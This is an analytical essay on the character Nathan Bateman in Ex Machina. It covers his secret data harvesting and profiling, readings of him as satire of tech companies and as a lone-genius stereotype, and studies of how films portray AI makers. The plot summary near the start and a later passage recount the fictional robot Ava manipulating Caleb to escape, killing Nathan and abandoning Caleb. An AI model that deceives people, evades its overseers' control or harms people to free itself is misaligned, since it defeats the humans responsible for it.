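# Nathan Bateman in Ex Machina: the lone technology founder and the data behind his AI

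## Nathan, his company and the making of Ava

*Ex Machina* is a science fiction film by the English writer Alex Garland, and the first he directed. It premiered in London in December 2014 and reached British cinemas in January 2015 and American ones that April. Nearly all of it takes place in the home of Nathan Bateman (Oscar Isaac), the founder and chief executive of Blue Book, a search engine company. Caleb Smith (Domhnall Gleeson) is a young programmer who works for him, and Ava (Alicia Vikander) is a humanoid robot he has built in secret. Nathan speaks of "strong artificial intelligence", now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

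Interpretations of Nathan differ. *Rick Edwards Selects Ex Machina* (2017), a programme note from BAFTA, the British film academy, describes him as a caricature of Silicon Valley tycoons, a mad scientist in the line of Frankenstein, and a powerful man who thinks the rules no longer apply to him. All of this rests on a handful of scenes, in which Nathan himself tells viewers most of what they learn about the making of Ava.

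Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)* is a transcript of the released film. Hugging Face hosts a copy of Garland's screenplay, whose scene directions settle some points that the dialogue leaves open. The two versions differ in places. For example, Caleb is 26 in the film and 24 in the screenplay.

### The plot

Caleb wins a staff lottery for a week with Nathan, and a helicopter drops him near a remote house that is also a research facility. After Caleb signs a nondisclosure agreement, Nathan tells him that he has built an AI and wants Caleb to be the human in a Turing test. In the usual test, a person converses with a hidden machine, which passes if the person cannot tell that it is a machine. In Nathan's version, Caleb will see that Ava is a robot and must say whether he still feels that she is conscious. They talk through a glass wall, and Caleb falls for her. Ava can cause power cuts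 by overloading the supply, and while Nathan's cameras are off, she warns Caleb against him. Caleb learns that Nathan means to wipe Ava's memories for the next model. He steals Nathan's keycard, finds recordings of earlier captive androids, and discovers that Kyoko, the silent housekeeper, is also an android. He and Ava plan an escape. Nathan, who has overheard them through a battery-powered camera, tells Caleb that the real test was whether Ava could use him to get out. But Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors to open in a power cut. Ava gets out, and she and Kyoko stab Nathan to death, though he disables Kyoko in the fight. Ava covers her body with skin from the older androids, leaves Caleb locked inside and flies out on the helicopter that had come for him.

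### Blue Book and the estate

Ava says that Blue Book handles an average of 94% of all internet searches. Until that week she had met nobody but Nathan, but Caleb, who works on the search engine's algorithms in the screenplay, tells her the figure is exactly right. Caleb also says that Nathan wrote the company's base code at 13, which he ranks with Mozart's achievements. The name Blue Book refers to notes by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ex Machina [film]* identifies as *The Blue and Brown Books* (1958). In the released film nobody mentions a board, a shareholder or another executive.

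Nathan lives far from his staff. When Caleb asks the pilot how long it will take to reach the estate, the pilot says they have been flying over it for two hours. The pilot is not allowed to go up to the building, so Caleb walks the last stretch along a river. In the script, the pilot has never met Nathan. He once saw a figure on a mountain ridge and assumed it was Nathan because there was no one else for a hundred miles. The script and Scientific American both place the estate in Alaska, although Garland filmed the exteriors in Norway.

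At the entrance, an automated console photographs Caleb and issues him a keycard. The card opens only some doors, which Nathan presents as a favour because Caleb never has to wonder what he is allowed to do. Caleb's bedroom is underground and has no windows. When the main power fails, every door in the building seals, as Caleb discovers on his first night when he can't get through one. Nathan's card opens the rest of the house, including the study where he watches the camera feeds. In the script, one of those cameras is behind Caleb's bathroom mirror.

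### How Nathan says he made Ava

On the first evening, Caleb tries to get Nathan to explain how Ava works. He has noticed that her language seems stochastic, meaning that chance enters into what she says next, and he guesses that she is some sort of hybrid system. Nathan cuts him off, saying he wants a beer and a conversation, "not a seminar". Later, in the laboratory where he built Ava, Nathan gives a couple of short speeches about data. He admits to another use of data only when Caleb corners him on the last night. These uses differ a good deal in whose data Nathan took and what he did with it, though they are easy to confuse.

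Ava's command of faces and voices came from mobile phones. Nathan had struggled to get an AI to read and copy facial expressions. He points out that nearly every phone has a camera, a microphone and a means of sending data, so he switched on all the cameras and microphones, across the whole planet, and routed what they picked up through Blue Book. He calls the result a "limitless resource of vocal and facial interaction". Today this would be called training data, the recorded examples from which a model learns. Faces and voices can also serve as biometric data, measurements of the body that can identify a person, but Nathan shows no interest in who these people were and wanted only to learn how faces move when people talk.

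By Nathan's account, Ava's software is based on search records. When Caleb asks about the software, Nathan invites him to guess, and Caleb answers "Blue Book". Nathan nods in the screenplay, but in the film he carries on talking. He says owning a search engine was like striking oil in a world without the internal combustion engine, because nobody knew what to do with so much raw material. His competitors tried to make money from it through shopping and social media. They thought searches were a map of what people were thinking, but Nathan saw a map of *how* people were thinking, with all its impulse and disorder. Such records are behavioural data, which show what people do, including their searches, clicks and pauses, rather than what they choose to publish. Nathan never explains how he got from a log of queries to a mind. He says little more about the hardware, only that Ava's brain is a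 "structured gel" that can rearrange itself at the molecular level while keeping enough of its form to hold memories.

Nathan also used Caleb's own searches for profiling, which means using a person's data to predict or influence that same person. Caleb works out that he was invited because of his search history, and Nathan concedes that it showed "a good kid" with a moral compass. Caleb adds that it also showed he had no family and no girlfriend. He then asks whether Nathan designed Ava's face from his pornography profile. Nathan groans, and when Caleb presses him he replies that a search engine ought to be good for something. He neither confirms nor denies it, but the exchange makes little sense if the answer is no. The timing is at least possible, because in the script's version of the laboratory the synthetic faces hang separately on stands, so Nathan could have fitted Ava's after he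 had settled on Caleb.

Nathan used data from the world's phone and search users to build Ava, but none of them mattered to him as individuals. He chose Caleb individually, using his searches to identify him as a man who would want to rescue her. Nothing in the dialogue suggests that Caleb's searches taught Ava how to think.

### Secrecy, and the people who helped without knowing

Caleb signs the nondisclosure agreement before he knows what he is promising to keep secret. It commits him to a "regular data audit with unlimited access", so that Blue Book can check that he has told no one, by any means, in public or in private. Caleb thinks he needs a lawyer. Nathan calls the agreement standard, then cheerfully admits that it isn't when Caleb doubts him. Caleb signs after Nathan tells him that he is free to spend the week playing pool instead and regret it for the rest of his life.

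That night Caleb tries the telephone, which needs a keycard, but his does not work. Nathan, who has been in the room the whole time, apologises and explains that Caleb is still "kind of an unknown". Nathan claims over dinner that Kyoko understands no English, which makes her a "firewall against leaks" and lets him discuss trade secrets in front of her.

The lottery is the most elaborate of these arrangements, since it had to fool the whole company. The film opens with Caleb reading at his desk that he has won, as texts pour in and colleagues clap him on the back. The scene led the reviewer in The Millions' *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) to wonder whether random selection still exists for people who are tracked online. Several days in, Caleb tells Nathan that nobody would pick the examiner for such a test at random, when the winner might have been the man who fixes the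 air conditioning. Nathan agrees that the competition was a "smokescreen" to hide what he was doing and why he needed Caleb. In the script he adds that Blue Book's employees were a convenient pool because the company had already screened them for loyalty.

Nathan still depends on several groups of people. Workmen installed his generators. When the power keeps failing, Caleb suggests calling them back, and Nathan says he had them all killed because the house holds too much classified material. He is joking, though in the script Caleb glances at him to make sure. Nathan also says the phone manufacturers knew he was capturing faces and voices but could not accuse him without admitting that they were doing it themselves. The script puts huge metal crates with Chinese lettering beside the landing site, so somebody makes and ships his parts. Blue Book's programmers maintain the search engine that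 the project draws on. Nothing in the film or the script suggests that any of these people had heard of Ava.

Nathan built other androids before Ava. Caleb opens a folder on Nathan's computer that, in the screenplay, lists seven names: Jasmine, Katya, Jade, Lily, Amber, Kyoko and Ava. In the recordings, Katya lies limp and will not charge, and Jade beats on the glass in front of her until her forearms splinter while Nathan looks on. In the film, one of the androids repeatedly asks him why he won't let her out, and he answers that she is very special. In the script, he also explains that he stripped out Kyoko's higher functions and reprogrammed her for housework and sex.

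Nathan plans to build another model after Ava. He believes such machines were always going to arrive, and he expects the next one to be the real breakthrough, which he calls the "singularity", the supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. To make it, he will download Ava's mind and add the new routines he has been writing. He will keep her body, but the process involves a partial reformatting, he says, "so the memories go".

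### What happens on screen and what Nathan only claims

Ava tells Caleb that Nathan lies about "everything". She is a prisoner who needs Caleb's help, so her word alone is weak evidence, but the events of the week support it on several points. The agreement Nathan called standard was not, and he chose Caleb himself rather than by lottery. When Caleb works this out, Nathan says he picked him as the most talented coder in the company, but later takes this back and says Caleb is "even pretty good". He gives his word that Ava is not pretending to like Caleb, then suggests to him a few days later that she has been. He is also careless with the truth in smaller matters. When Caleb arrives, he says that creating a conscious machine would belong to the history of gods. By that evening Nathan is practising how he will tell the story in future, with Caleb looking up and telling him that he is God.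 Caleb objects that he never said so, to no effect.

Some of the story does not depend on Nathan's honesty. Ava exists and can hold a conversation. She can also read faces, since she catches Caleb lying about his favourite colour and his earliest memory. The film also shows the older androids in their cabinets and the surveillance of the house.

Critics have mostly believed Nathan's claim that he took data for Ava from every phone on Earth. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction writes of stolen data, The New Atlantis' *Mind Games* of hacked cameras and microphones, and Booker Horror's *Ex Machina (2014, Director Alex Garland)* of an "astounding fact". Yet no one else in the film confirms the claim, and Nathan's remark about the manufacturers conveniently explains why no one would. The best support comes from the opening pages of Garland's script, which show Caleb at the office through his monitor's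 webcam and his phone's camera, while facial recognition software tracks his expressions. This makes the phone capture easier to believe, but it shows only one office in a company that Nathan runs. The only evidence for the search records is Caleb's guess and Nathan's speech. The profiling is better supported, because Caleb deduces it himself and Nathan admits it with nothing to gain.

### Sole inventor and sole controller

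Nathan is both Ava's sole inventor and her sole controller. He does the technical work alone, and nobody else can overrule his decisions about her. The two roles need not go together. If he had hired a thousand engineers to build her, he would no longer have been her sole inventor, but he could still have kept the only card that opened her door.

The evidence that Nathan invented Ava alone is weaker than it seems. No colleague appears in the laboratory, and he talks about writing routines himself, but otherwise viewers have only his word. His account leaves out the programmers who kept Blue Book running while he drew on its records.

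Nathan's control, by contrast, is visible in almost every scene. He decides who enters the house, who can make phone calls, and which androids keep their memories. When Ava asks Caleb what will happen to her if she fails his test, he can only tell her that it isn't up to him. She asks why it should be up to anyone. Caleb has no one to appeal to, inside the company or outside it, so he gets Nathan drunk and takes his keycard. He has it for part of one night, long enough to change what the doors do when the power fails.

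## Nathan as satire of technology companies

Satire exaggerates a recognisable target to criticise it. Interviewers in 2015 easily recognised such a target in Nathan, and most compared Blue Book to Google. But a character needs more than a technology founder's speech and dress to be satire. Viewers must also see an exaggerated version of something real companies do, and think worse of those companies as well as of Nathan.

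### What Garland said in 2015

Garland was fairly consistent about his target in interviews when the film opened in the United States. In Time Out's *Writer-director Alex Garland talks 'Ex Machina' and A.I*, he said he had not based Nathan "on any CEO, more the companies". He was struck by the way they talk, and did an impression of a company that insists it is your mate, suggests hanging out and meanwhile asks for all your money and personal information. He found it funny that corporations making more money than anyone ever had would adopt such a relaxed manner. On NPR he did nearly the same impression, with the company now rifling through your address book, and connected it with Nathan's fondness for "dude" and "bro". When an interviewer in The Verge's *Machine anxiety* (2015) asked whether Nathan resembled anyone in particular, Garland said he had not aimed him at Mark Zuckerberg, the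 founder of Facebook, "or anything like that".

Garland was most blunt in Washington Free Beacon's *'Ex Machina'*, where he called the film "paranoid not about AIs, but about big tech companies". In the same conversation he also praised those companies, comparing Google to NASA in the 1960s because it spent huge sums on strange projects with no obvious way of making money. He told Time Out much the same and added that he loved some of what these companies were doing. He objected to their power, and said he didn't really care whether they were doing anything wrong, because anyone that powerful needs oversight by outsiders who can see what they are doing and stop it.

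That is an unusual position for a satirist, and Nathan illustrates it rather badly because he does so much wrong. If the trouble with technology companies is that nobody can check them, Garland could have made the point with a pleasant Nathan who treated his androids well. Garland was also promoting a film in his interviews, often to journalists who had brought up Google before he did. The interviews are good evidence of what he intended, but whether he succeeded depends on the scenes.

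### "Can we just be two guys?"

Caleb arrives in a suit and finds Nathan on the terrace in a vest, hitting a punching bag. Within a minute or so, Nathan says that Caleb is freaked out by the helicopter, the mountains, the house and meeting his boss. He asks whether they can "just be two guys" and drop "the whole employer-employee thing". Caleb agrees, though as Nathan's employee he has little choice.

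Only Nathan, as the boss, can make that offer, and he takes it back when it suits him. On the first night, he calls the two of them "instant pals" even while explaining why Caleb may not use the telephone. *Self-Worship as a Vanishing Act*, in Tiny Mix Tapes, similarly observes that despite Nathan's down-to-earth posturing, his every gesture shows that he knows what he is worth.

The fullest account of this behaviour comes from Law (2017), in *Representation of gender and power structures*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna. Law draws on the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's description of a kind of modern boss who wears jeans to work, hugs his staff, asks crude questions about their sex lives and still gives them orders. His employees have to obey him while pretending that a friend is asking. Žižek thought their first step towards freedom was to make him behave like a boss.

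Law argues that Nathan profits from friendliness because friends do each other favours without paying for them. Neither man mentions money when Caleb agrees to test Ava. The argument is a little unfair to Nathan, since Caleb thinks at the time that he has won a prize, and people don't usually ask whether a prize includes pay. But the general point holds, because Nathan still gets a week of skilled work and Caleb thanks him for it.

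Law also thinks Nathan uses vulgarity to avoid questions. When Caleb asks why he gave Ava sexuality, Nathan ends up explaining how a person might have sex with her. Law leaves out the serious argument Nathan has just made, that nobody can name a human or animal consciousness without a sexual dimension. A better example comes later, when Caleb confronts Nathan about tearing up one of Ava's drawings. Nathan replies that he is going to tear up the dance floor, and he and Kyoko start dancing to disco.

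The "dude" talk works as satire. Anyone who has had a boss like Nathan will recognise him, but the film exaggerates the power behind his casual manner. An ordinary informal boss can hold back a promotion, whereas Nathan controls whether Caleb can leave his bedroom. The short scene at Blue Book's office makes the same joke more quietly. Law points out the glass walls and open plan, which suggest a sociable workplace, and the earphones that Caleb keeps in while his colleagues congratulate him.

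### The gym, the retreat and the contract

Nathan greets Caleb by saying he has a terrible hangover, and explains that he compensates for a heavy night with exercise and antioxidants the next morning. Law reads this as consumerism applied to the body, with more alcohol calling for more antioxidants. Garland gave a more specific explanation, telling NPR that men in the technology world know they have a geeky image and often fight against it, and that they seem to spend a lot of time in the gym and adopt "alpha personas" they didn't use to have. Oscar Isaac said on The Dinner Party Download that Nathan is "almost gratuitously working out", and CBR's *Before 'Star Wars' and 'X-Men,' Oscar Isaac Embraces Sci-Fi With 'Ex Machina'* reports that the exercise was already in the script.

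Garland included the gym deliberately, with real people in mind. But they were founders, which doesn't fit well with his claim that he modelled Nathan on companies, since hangovers and boxing are traits of a person. The joke makes a certain kind of rich man look silly, and perhaps a bit frightening, but it doesn't address anything his company does.

Nathan's estate is better evidence that the film satirizes technology companies. The Center for Genetics and Society's piece *Ex Machina* calls Caleb's prize a "coder's dream vacation", and Caleb clearly expects something similar until Nathan tells him that the building is a research facility, not a house. The scene satirizes companies that present the workplace as somewhere to relax. Law lists the comforts that people associate with Silicon Valley, including table tennis, free coffee and doughnuts, flexible hours and hardly any dress code, and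 adds that fun stops being fun once it becomes an obligation. Caleb is at work throughout his stay, even when Nathan is urging him to drink, talk and dance.

The look of Nathan's home is harder to read as satire. The critic for Christianity Today (2015) thought it resembled a Bond villain's lair designed by Frank Lloyd Wright, and villains lived in remote modern fortresses long before search engines existed. Garland's explanation to Time Out was mostly about money. He had $15 million, much of it set aside for effects, and needed a home for one of the richest men on the planet. He looked first in the Alps, which he found too cute, and then found striking modern buildings in remote parts of Norway. All The Right Movies identifies the one he used for the exterior as the Juvet Landscape Hotel.

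Law compares the nondisclosure agreement to the terms of service that people accept from Google and Facebook without reading them. The comparison isn't exact, because Caleb reads the agreement and balks at it, but the choice is set up in the same way. Caleb is free to refuse and play pool, just as someone who declines a company's terms is free to do without the service everyone else uses. Garland told The Verge that people may have no realistic choice about dealing with the big technology companies, since avoiding them would mean having no phone, bank card or computer.

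In *The Technologized Creation*, an article in the German journal *Zeitschrift für Fantastikforschung*, Sezi and Woitkowski (2021) call the agreement a devil's pact, in which Nathan offers secret knowledge in exchange for a signature. This reading fits the scene at least as well as the comparison to terms of service, because Caleb has to sign before Nathan will tell him the secret. But stories about pacts with the devil are centuries older than software companies, so the scene can't count as evidence for the satirical reading alone.

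### Who made Ava?

Law's larger argument applies Karl Marx's idea of alienation to Blue Book's workers. Marx used the word for the condition of workers who each do a fragment of a job, without seeing the whole or owning what they make. By Nathan's own account, he could not have made Ava without the searches and conversations of an enormous number of people. Law therefore counts her as the product of Blue Book's users and employees, although she seems to be the creation of one man. Caleb, one of those employees, meets her as a stranger and needs his boss's permission to be in the room.

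This argument is the most useful academic support for reading Nathan as a satire of companies, because it draws attention to the company, which the film hardly shows. It makes Nathan's claim to sole authorship look like the familiar business habit of crediting a founder with the work of thousands of people. However, it relies on Nathan's account of where the data came from, and he is unreliable. It also stretches Marx's theory, which concerns waged workers, to cover people who use a search engine, whom nobody employs to do so. Law deals with this by treating their use as a trade of data for a free service.

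Nathan's apparent indifference to profit is a bigger difficulty for reading him as satire of technology companies. He never talks about selling Ava, and he scorns his rivals for chasing money. Law nevertheless calls him a modern version of the traditional capitalist and says that he keeps Ava's workings secret so that he can dominate the market. Garland's comparison with NASA may help here, since he was thinking of the part of Google that spends money on grand projects with no obvious return. Similarly, Sezi and Woitkowski say that data from Nathan's search engine, Blue Book, gave him both the wealth and the technical means to build Ava. On this view, Nathan makes his money from the search engine and spends it on Ava.

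Nathan sounds most like a company when Caleb asks why he made Ava. He answers that strong AI has been inevitable for decades, and that he sees her less as a decision than as "just an evolution". Caleb doesn't challenge this. Law interprets the answer as Nathan describing his private project as a natural process, which spares him from having to justify it.

Sezi and Woitkowski mainly argue that Garland presents present-day debates about technology through old stories of creation. They compare Nathan to Steve Jobs and Elon Musk, and say he matches the media's portrayal of Silicon Valley bosses as gods. This complicates the satirical reading, because satire is supposed to diminish a man whom myth would make grander. Garland does some of each, giving Nathan a wilderness and a creation of his own but also showing him misquote an employee as having called him God.

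Nathan flatters Caleb by telling him that he wasn't lucky, he was chosen. Sezi and Woitkowski's best observation is that Nathan actually chose him for being ordinary. This is a good joke about personalisation, the practice of fitting a service to each customer. The company makes Caleb feel singled out after learning from its records what type of person he is.

### Whether Nathan is putting it on

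Garland raised a doubt about how far viewers should believe in Nathan's personality. He told NPR that Nathan is playing "a kind of meta-game" and may be presenting himself as predatory, misogynistic and threatening on purpose. In The Verge, he explained that the experiment requires Caleb to want to rescue Ava, so Nathan plays Bluebeard, the folk-tale husband who murders his wives, and lets Caleb cast himself as the hero. Garland mentioned a conversation midway through the film in which Nathan teases Caleb by sounding illiberal, until Caleb suspects him of racism. If Nathan is only acting like a brute, he is a poor guide to how technology bosses behave.

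The excuse that Nathan is putting on an act covers only part of his behaviour. The experiment requires him to seem menacing, but he uses the "dude" talk to put Caleb at ease. The worst evidence against him is in the recordings of the earlier androids, which date from before Caleb was involved. An act also doesn't seem to count against the satire, because Garland's complaint about technology companies was that they put on a personality to get things out of people.

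Another of Garland's remarks to The Verge fits the satirical reading less well. He expected audiences to distrust Nathan automatically, because they distrust the heads of large companies, and he wanted to see whether this would stop them listening to him. Garland said that Nathan often sounds unreasonable but that what he says might be true. The plot supports Nathan on at least one point, since he suggests that Ava has been pretending to like Caleb, and she later leaves Caleb locked in the building. Garland would probably not have made Nathan right about this if he had only wanted to mock him.

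### Isaac's models

Isaac says in Blurpfeed's *Inventing The Bro-Tech Genius In "Ex Machina"* (2015) that he "didn't look at the people in tech world at all" when he prepared for the part. Instead, he asked Garland for videos of the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Daniel Dennett discussing language and consciousness. He told Complex (2015) that his two big influences were the American chess champion Bobby Fischer and the film director Stanley Kubrick.

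Oscar Isaac drew on Stanley Kubrick for Nathan's appearance and Bronx-inflected accent, and on Bobby Fischer for his psychology, according to The Austin Chronicle's *The Fembot Gambit* (2015). In SlashFilm's *This Legendary Director Served As Inspiration For Oscar Isaac's Ex Machina Character*, Isaac mentions Kubrick's bald head, glasses and "big owl eyes". In ETonline's *'Ex Machina' Actor Oscar Isaac Talks Growing Beards*, he says Fischer interested him as a brilliant misanthrope who was so trapped in his own mind that he became paranoid about everything outside it. He told Bustle that Fischer was also a recluse who showed some aspects of himself and hid others, a description that also fits Nathan. Nathan's punching bag has a precedent in Fischer's physical training, since Isaac told CBR that Fischer had an Olympic trainer while he prepared to play the Soviets.

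None of this rules out satire, because Isaac was working from lines Garland had already written. In *Oscar Isaac on Playing an Eccentric Tech Genius in Ex Machina*, he says he got his sense of Nathan's rhythm from the dialogue. He also guesses that Garland combined a few different people to create Nathan, though he admits they never discussed it. Garland's interviews don't support this guess.

Still, Isaac's choices affect what audiences see. He told SlashFilm that he began by asking himself whom he considered a genius, though a satire of corporate chumminess doesn't really need a genius. He told CBR that he and Garland gave Nathan very long hair for a while, because a man living alone on a mountain would have no reason to cut it, but they dropped the idea. With long hair, Nathan would have looked like a hermit rather than a chief executive.

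Garland told *Time Out* that Nathan is Kurtz, from Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, a man who has "spent too much time up-river". He said he knew from writing novels that people left without company become eccentric very quickly. He thought this bore directly on the big technology companies but didn't say how, and the connection isn't obvious, since thousands of people work at Google. Nathan also differs from Kurtz in that he owns his company, while Kurtz works for a trading company that sends him up the river for ivory.

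### A villain who lets companies off

Garland was worried about companies that collected a great deal of information while sounding friendly, and many of the people involved no doubt meant well. The film presents this through one wicked man. Someone who uses a search engine every day can watch Nathan imprison his androids and feel reassured, since whoever runs the search engine presumably does nothing of the kind. The problem also seems to end when Ava and Kyoko kill him, though nothing in the film suggests that Blue Book stops handling the world's searches.

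An essay on The Society Pages, a sociology site, offers a way to defend Nathan's excesses as part of the satire. It presents his hoarding of data, his surveillance and his ownership of other beings as parts of a single patriarchal outlook. The captive androids then belong to the same criticism as the phone cameras, because in both cases Nathan uses people, or something very like people, without asking. This reading is persuasive about Nathan, but it makes the target men who feel entitled to own others, many of whom have never worked in technology. Garland seems to accept this, since he told The Verge that he wouldn't limit the film's treatment of women to the tech world.

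Garland said he was aiming at companies, but later writers have mostly linked Nathan to individual founders. Isaacson (2021), in *Ex Machina Redux*, returned to the film after the novelist Douglas Coupland published a defence of Musk, and drew from it a lesson about refusing the future offered by "our tech bro overlords". SlashFilm's *How Bobby Fischer Served As Inspiration For Oscar Isaac's Ex Machina Performance* treats Musk's purchase of Twitter as a good moment to discuss the "genius" tech bro, with Nathan as the example. Garland is partly responsible for this focus on founders, because he gave the film's company one visible boss and no board.

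Garland put more of a company on screen in *Devs* (2020), a television series about a quantum computing firm called Amaya. Its founder, Forest, is soft-spoken, grieves for his daughter and lacks Nathan's swagger. Like Nathan, he has a secret project, but a team of programmers works on it and a head of security guards it. When a new recruit tries to steal the code, the head of security kills him while Forest looks on. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan only jokes about having the workmen killed, and no one on his staff has a job like the security head's.

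## Nathan as the lone genius of film tradition

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan works without a team, like the creators of artificial life in many older stories. Sceptical critics therefore see him as an updated stock character. They find him unoriginal, but their main complaint is that he gives people a false idea of who makes AI. Real AI laboratories need large staffs and a great deal of computing power, but someone who knows AI only from films might think a clever enough man could build it without either.

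### The solitary maker before Nathan

Critics have noted the film's resemblance to Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) more often than almost anything else about it, according to Booker Horror. Victor Frankenstein secretly makes a living creature and abandons it in horror, and it kills the people closest to him. Nathan also works in secret and his creation also turns on him, but he makes the opposite mistake and refuses to let her go. Isaac has since played Victor in Guillermo del Toro's 2025 film of the novel.

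The figure of the solitary scientist predates Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in science fiction films, traces him back to medieval portrayals of alchemists as mad and secretive. It also cites Roslynn Haynes, who studied scientists in fiction, on the belief that scientists work "alone and in isolated laboratories". Haynes described the typical scientist of popular imagination as a man of middle age or older who is bald or has a mass of hair like Einstein's. Isaac and Garland considered both looks for Nathan.

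Film's first famous robot-maker is Rotwang, in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927). *From Mary Shelley to Netflix* describes him as having the likeness of "the archetypal mad scientist". He builds a robot double of Maria, a woman whom the city's workers revere, on the orders of Joh Fredersen, who owns the city and wants to discredit her. Garland combines the two men in Nathan, who builds the robot and owns the company that pays for it. Nathan is more alone than Rotwang because he has no one to answer to.

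Booker Horror suggests that Nathan's seclusion could be unrealistic. Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg may have had a reputation for awkwardness, but they all ran large corporations, which meant constantly dealing with other people.

### Was Ava an accident?

Martin Robbins offered a way around this problem in his *Guardian* essay *Artificial Intelligence: Gods, Egos, and Ex-Machina*. He argued that no one man could both run Nathan's house and build a mind. Ava may therefore have arisen by accident from Blue Book's data, without Nathan being able to explain how.

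Robbins approached the film through religion. Duran (2016), in *AI's, Hubris, and the Death of God*, quotes him on "a funny symmetry in our attitudes to God and AIs". Robbins thought people had created God in their own image because they assumed that something as complicated as the world must have a humanlike being in charge. Viewers may make a similar assumption about Ava because she is very complicated and a brilliant man says he made her.

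Nathan's refusal to discuss how Ava works is the main clue that he may not have designed her mind himself. He isn't modest, and an explanation would let him show off. Secrecy doesn't explain the refusal either, because Caleb has signed the nondisclosure agreement. Caleb is also one of the few people who could follow the answer. When Nathan does talk about her software, he describes the search records and the finished mind but not how he got from one to the other. His remark that she was "just an evolution" would also fit if he had watched her mind develop without designing it.

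However, there are more ordinary explanations for all of this. Nathan wants to know how Caleb feels about Ava, and a technical lecture would get in the way. Garland also couldn't write a correct explanation of how to build a conscious machine, because nobody had one.

The claim about the house is weaker than the claim about the mind. Kyoko does Nathan's housework, and he brought in workmen for the generators. Before Kyoko existed, he could have hired people to cook and clean, since he is a billionaire.

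The earlier androids are the best evidence that Nathan didn't create AI by accident. He has built a series of them and is planning the next model. In the script he can also remove Kyoko's higher functions without breaking the rest of her, which suggests he knows what the parts do. This doesn't quite refute Robbins, since people can get good at making things they don't understand. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. Nathan might likewise have stumbled on a method that produced minds and improved it by trial and error.

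That weaker version fits the film better than a single lucky accident, although no scene requires it. It would also make Nathan a familiar kind of fraud, one who takes credit for something that came out of other people's data. Law reaches much the same conclusion in a Marxist argument about who made Ava.

### Counting the makers of AI on screen

In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and colleagues placed Nathan in a "Frankenstein-esque" role, alongside the makers in *Metropolis* and Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). They also tried to find out how common such characters are.

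The researchers started with 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. According to Barker's summary of the research, *How do you picture AI scientists?*, the films came from lists published by *The Guardian*, *Science*, *Wired UK* and others. The researchers found AI in 142 of the films, and 86 of those showed or mentioned someone who makes AI, for a total of 116 makers. They defined makers broadly, counting an emoji among a dozen robots, aliens and other non-humans, as well as nine corporations led by men.

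Cave and colleagues classed 38 of the makers, or 33%, as geniuses, and all but one of the 38 were male. They classed 14, or 12%, as child prodigies. Their public report gives an example of a genius instead of a definition: Tony Stark, the inventor in *Iron Man* (2008), who designed a circuit board at four and later in the series solves time travel in one night. Nathan, who was coding Blue Book at 13, would presumably count as a prodigy too. The University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, which announced the study, gives slightly different figures of 37 geniuses and 14% prodigies.

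A third is a large share, but two-thirds of screen AI makers are not geniuses, and a genius does not necessarily work alone. The University of Cambridge announcement names *Iron Man* and *Ex Machina* as films that promote AI as the product of "lone male geniuses", but it relies on examples because the report does not count makers who work by themselves. The figures on organisations are evidence against this picture. A corporation produces the AI in 32 of the 86 films, or 37%, and in 10 of those 32 no individual scientist is in charge. Military organisations produce it in 10 films.

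The report's case study of *Ex Machina* appears under corporations and the military, not under genius. Cave and colleagues describe Nathan as a "visionary CEO" whose genius made him rich enough to pay for a secluded base, where he can ignore society's rules and mistreat Caleb and the androids. Nathan is therefore a corporate creator in the report and a lone genius in the announcement. He is both, so viewers can find plenty of evidence for reading the film as a story about companies or as a Frankenstein story.

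The study can't establish how much AI films owe to *Frankenstein*, because the researchers defined AI as autonomous technology, and Barker notes that this excluded films about Frankenstein and his monster. Their comparison with Frankenstein is reasonable, but it rests on their judgement as critics rather than on the count.

Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, gathered plot synopses for 113 films about AI and used software to sort the text into six groups according to which words tended to occur together. The words "scientist" and "creation" are characteristic of only one group, which makes up about 17% of the sorted text. Almost half belongs to two groups full of words such as "battle", "shoot" and "gun". The machine's creator seems to have only a small part in much of AI cinema. In some well-known films, the creator is an organisation, such as the Tyrell Corporation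 in *Blade Runner* (1982) or the American government in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970).

The wording of a synopsis is a crude guide to who made what, but both studies suggest that Nathan belongs to a large minority of on-screen makers. The Good Robot, a podcast by two of the Cambridge researchers, describes him and Stark as part of an "epidemic" of conceited AI scientists on screen, though the report does not measure conceit.

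### What viewers take away

Cave and colleagues counted portrayals but did not test their effect on audiences, who might not believe in a character like Nathan even if every AI film had one. They worry mainly that films about male geniuses discourage women from careers in AI. They cite earlier research in which 63% of women working in science and technology named Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, as a role model. This suggests that a fictional scientist can encourage people, but the figure covers only women who entered the field, so it can't be used to estimate how many stayed away because of characters like Nathan.

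When Barker tried to picture an AI scientist from a film, he or she thought of Tony Stark or "the guy from Ex-Machina". This one viewer's experience suggests that Nathan is memorable, but it doesn't show that viewers think real AI scientists resemble him.

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) used focus groups and an online survey to find out what Americans knew about AI and whether entertainment had shaped that knowledge. Knowledge was patchy, and people's beliefs about AI in entertainment were associated with their beliefs about AI in reality. A survey can't determine whether films taught people what to expect or people judged films by what they already thought.

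*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, by Riek, Adams and Robinson, has the same difficulty. They asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen, and those who had seen more of them had more positive attitudes to robots. Perhaps the films improved their attitudes, but people who already like robots also have more reason to watch films about them.

These surveys deal with the machines, whereas the sceptical reading concerns the people who build them. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey in which 1,716 American adults rated AI scientists and scientists in general on a five-point scale. AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, against 3.91 for scientists in general. The gap was wider for trustworthiness, at 2.97 against 3.56. AI scientists scored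 lowest, at 2.33, on whether their work avoids unintended consequences.

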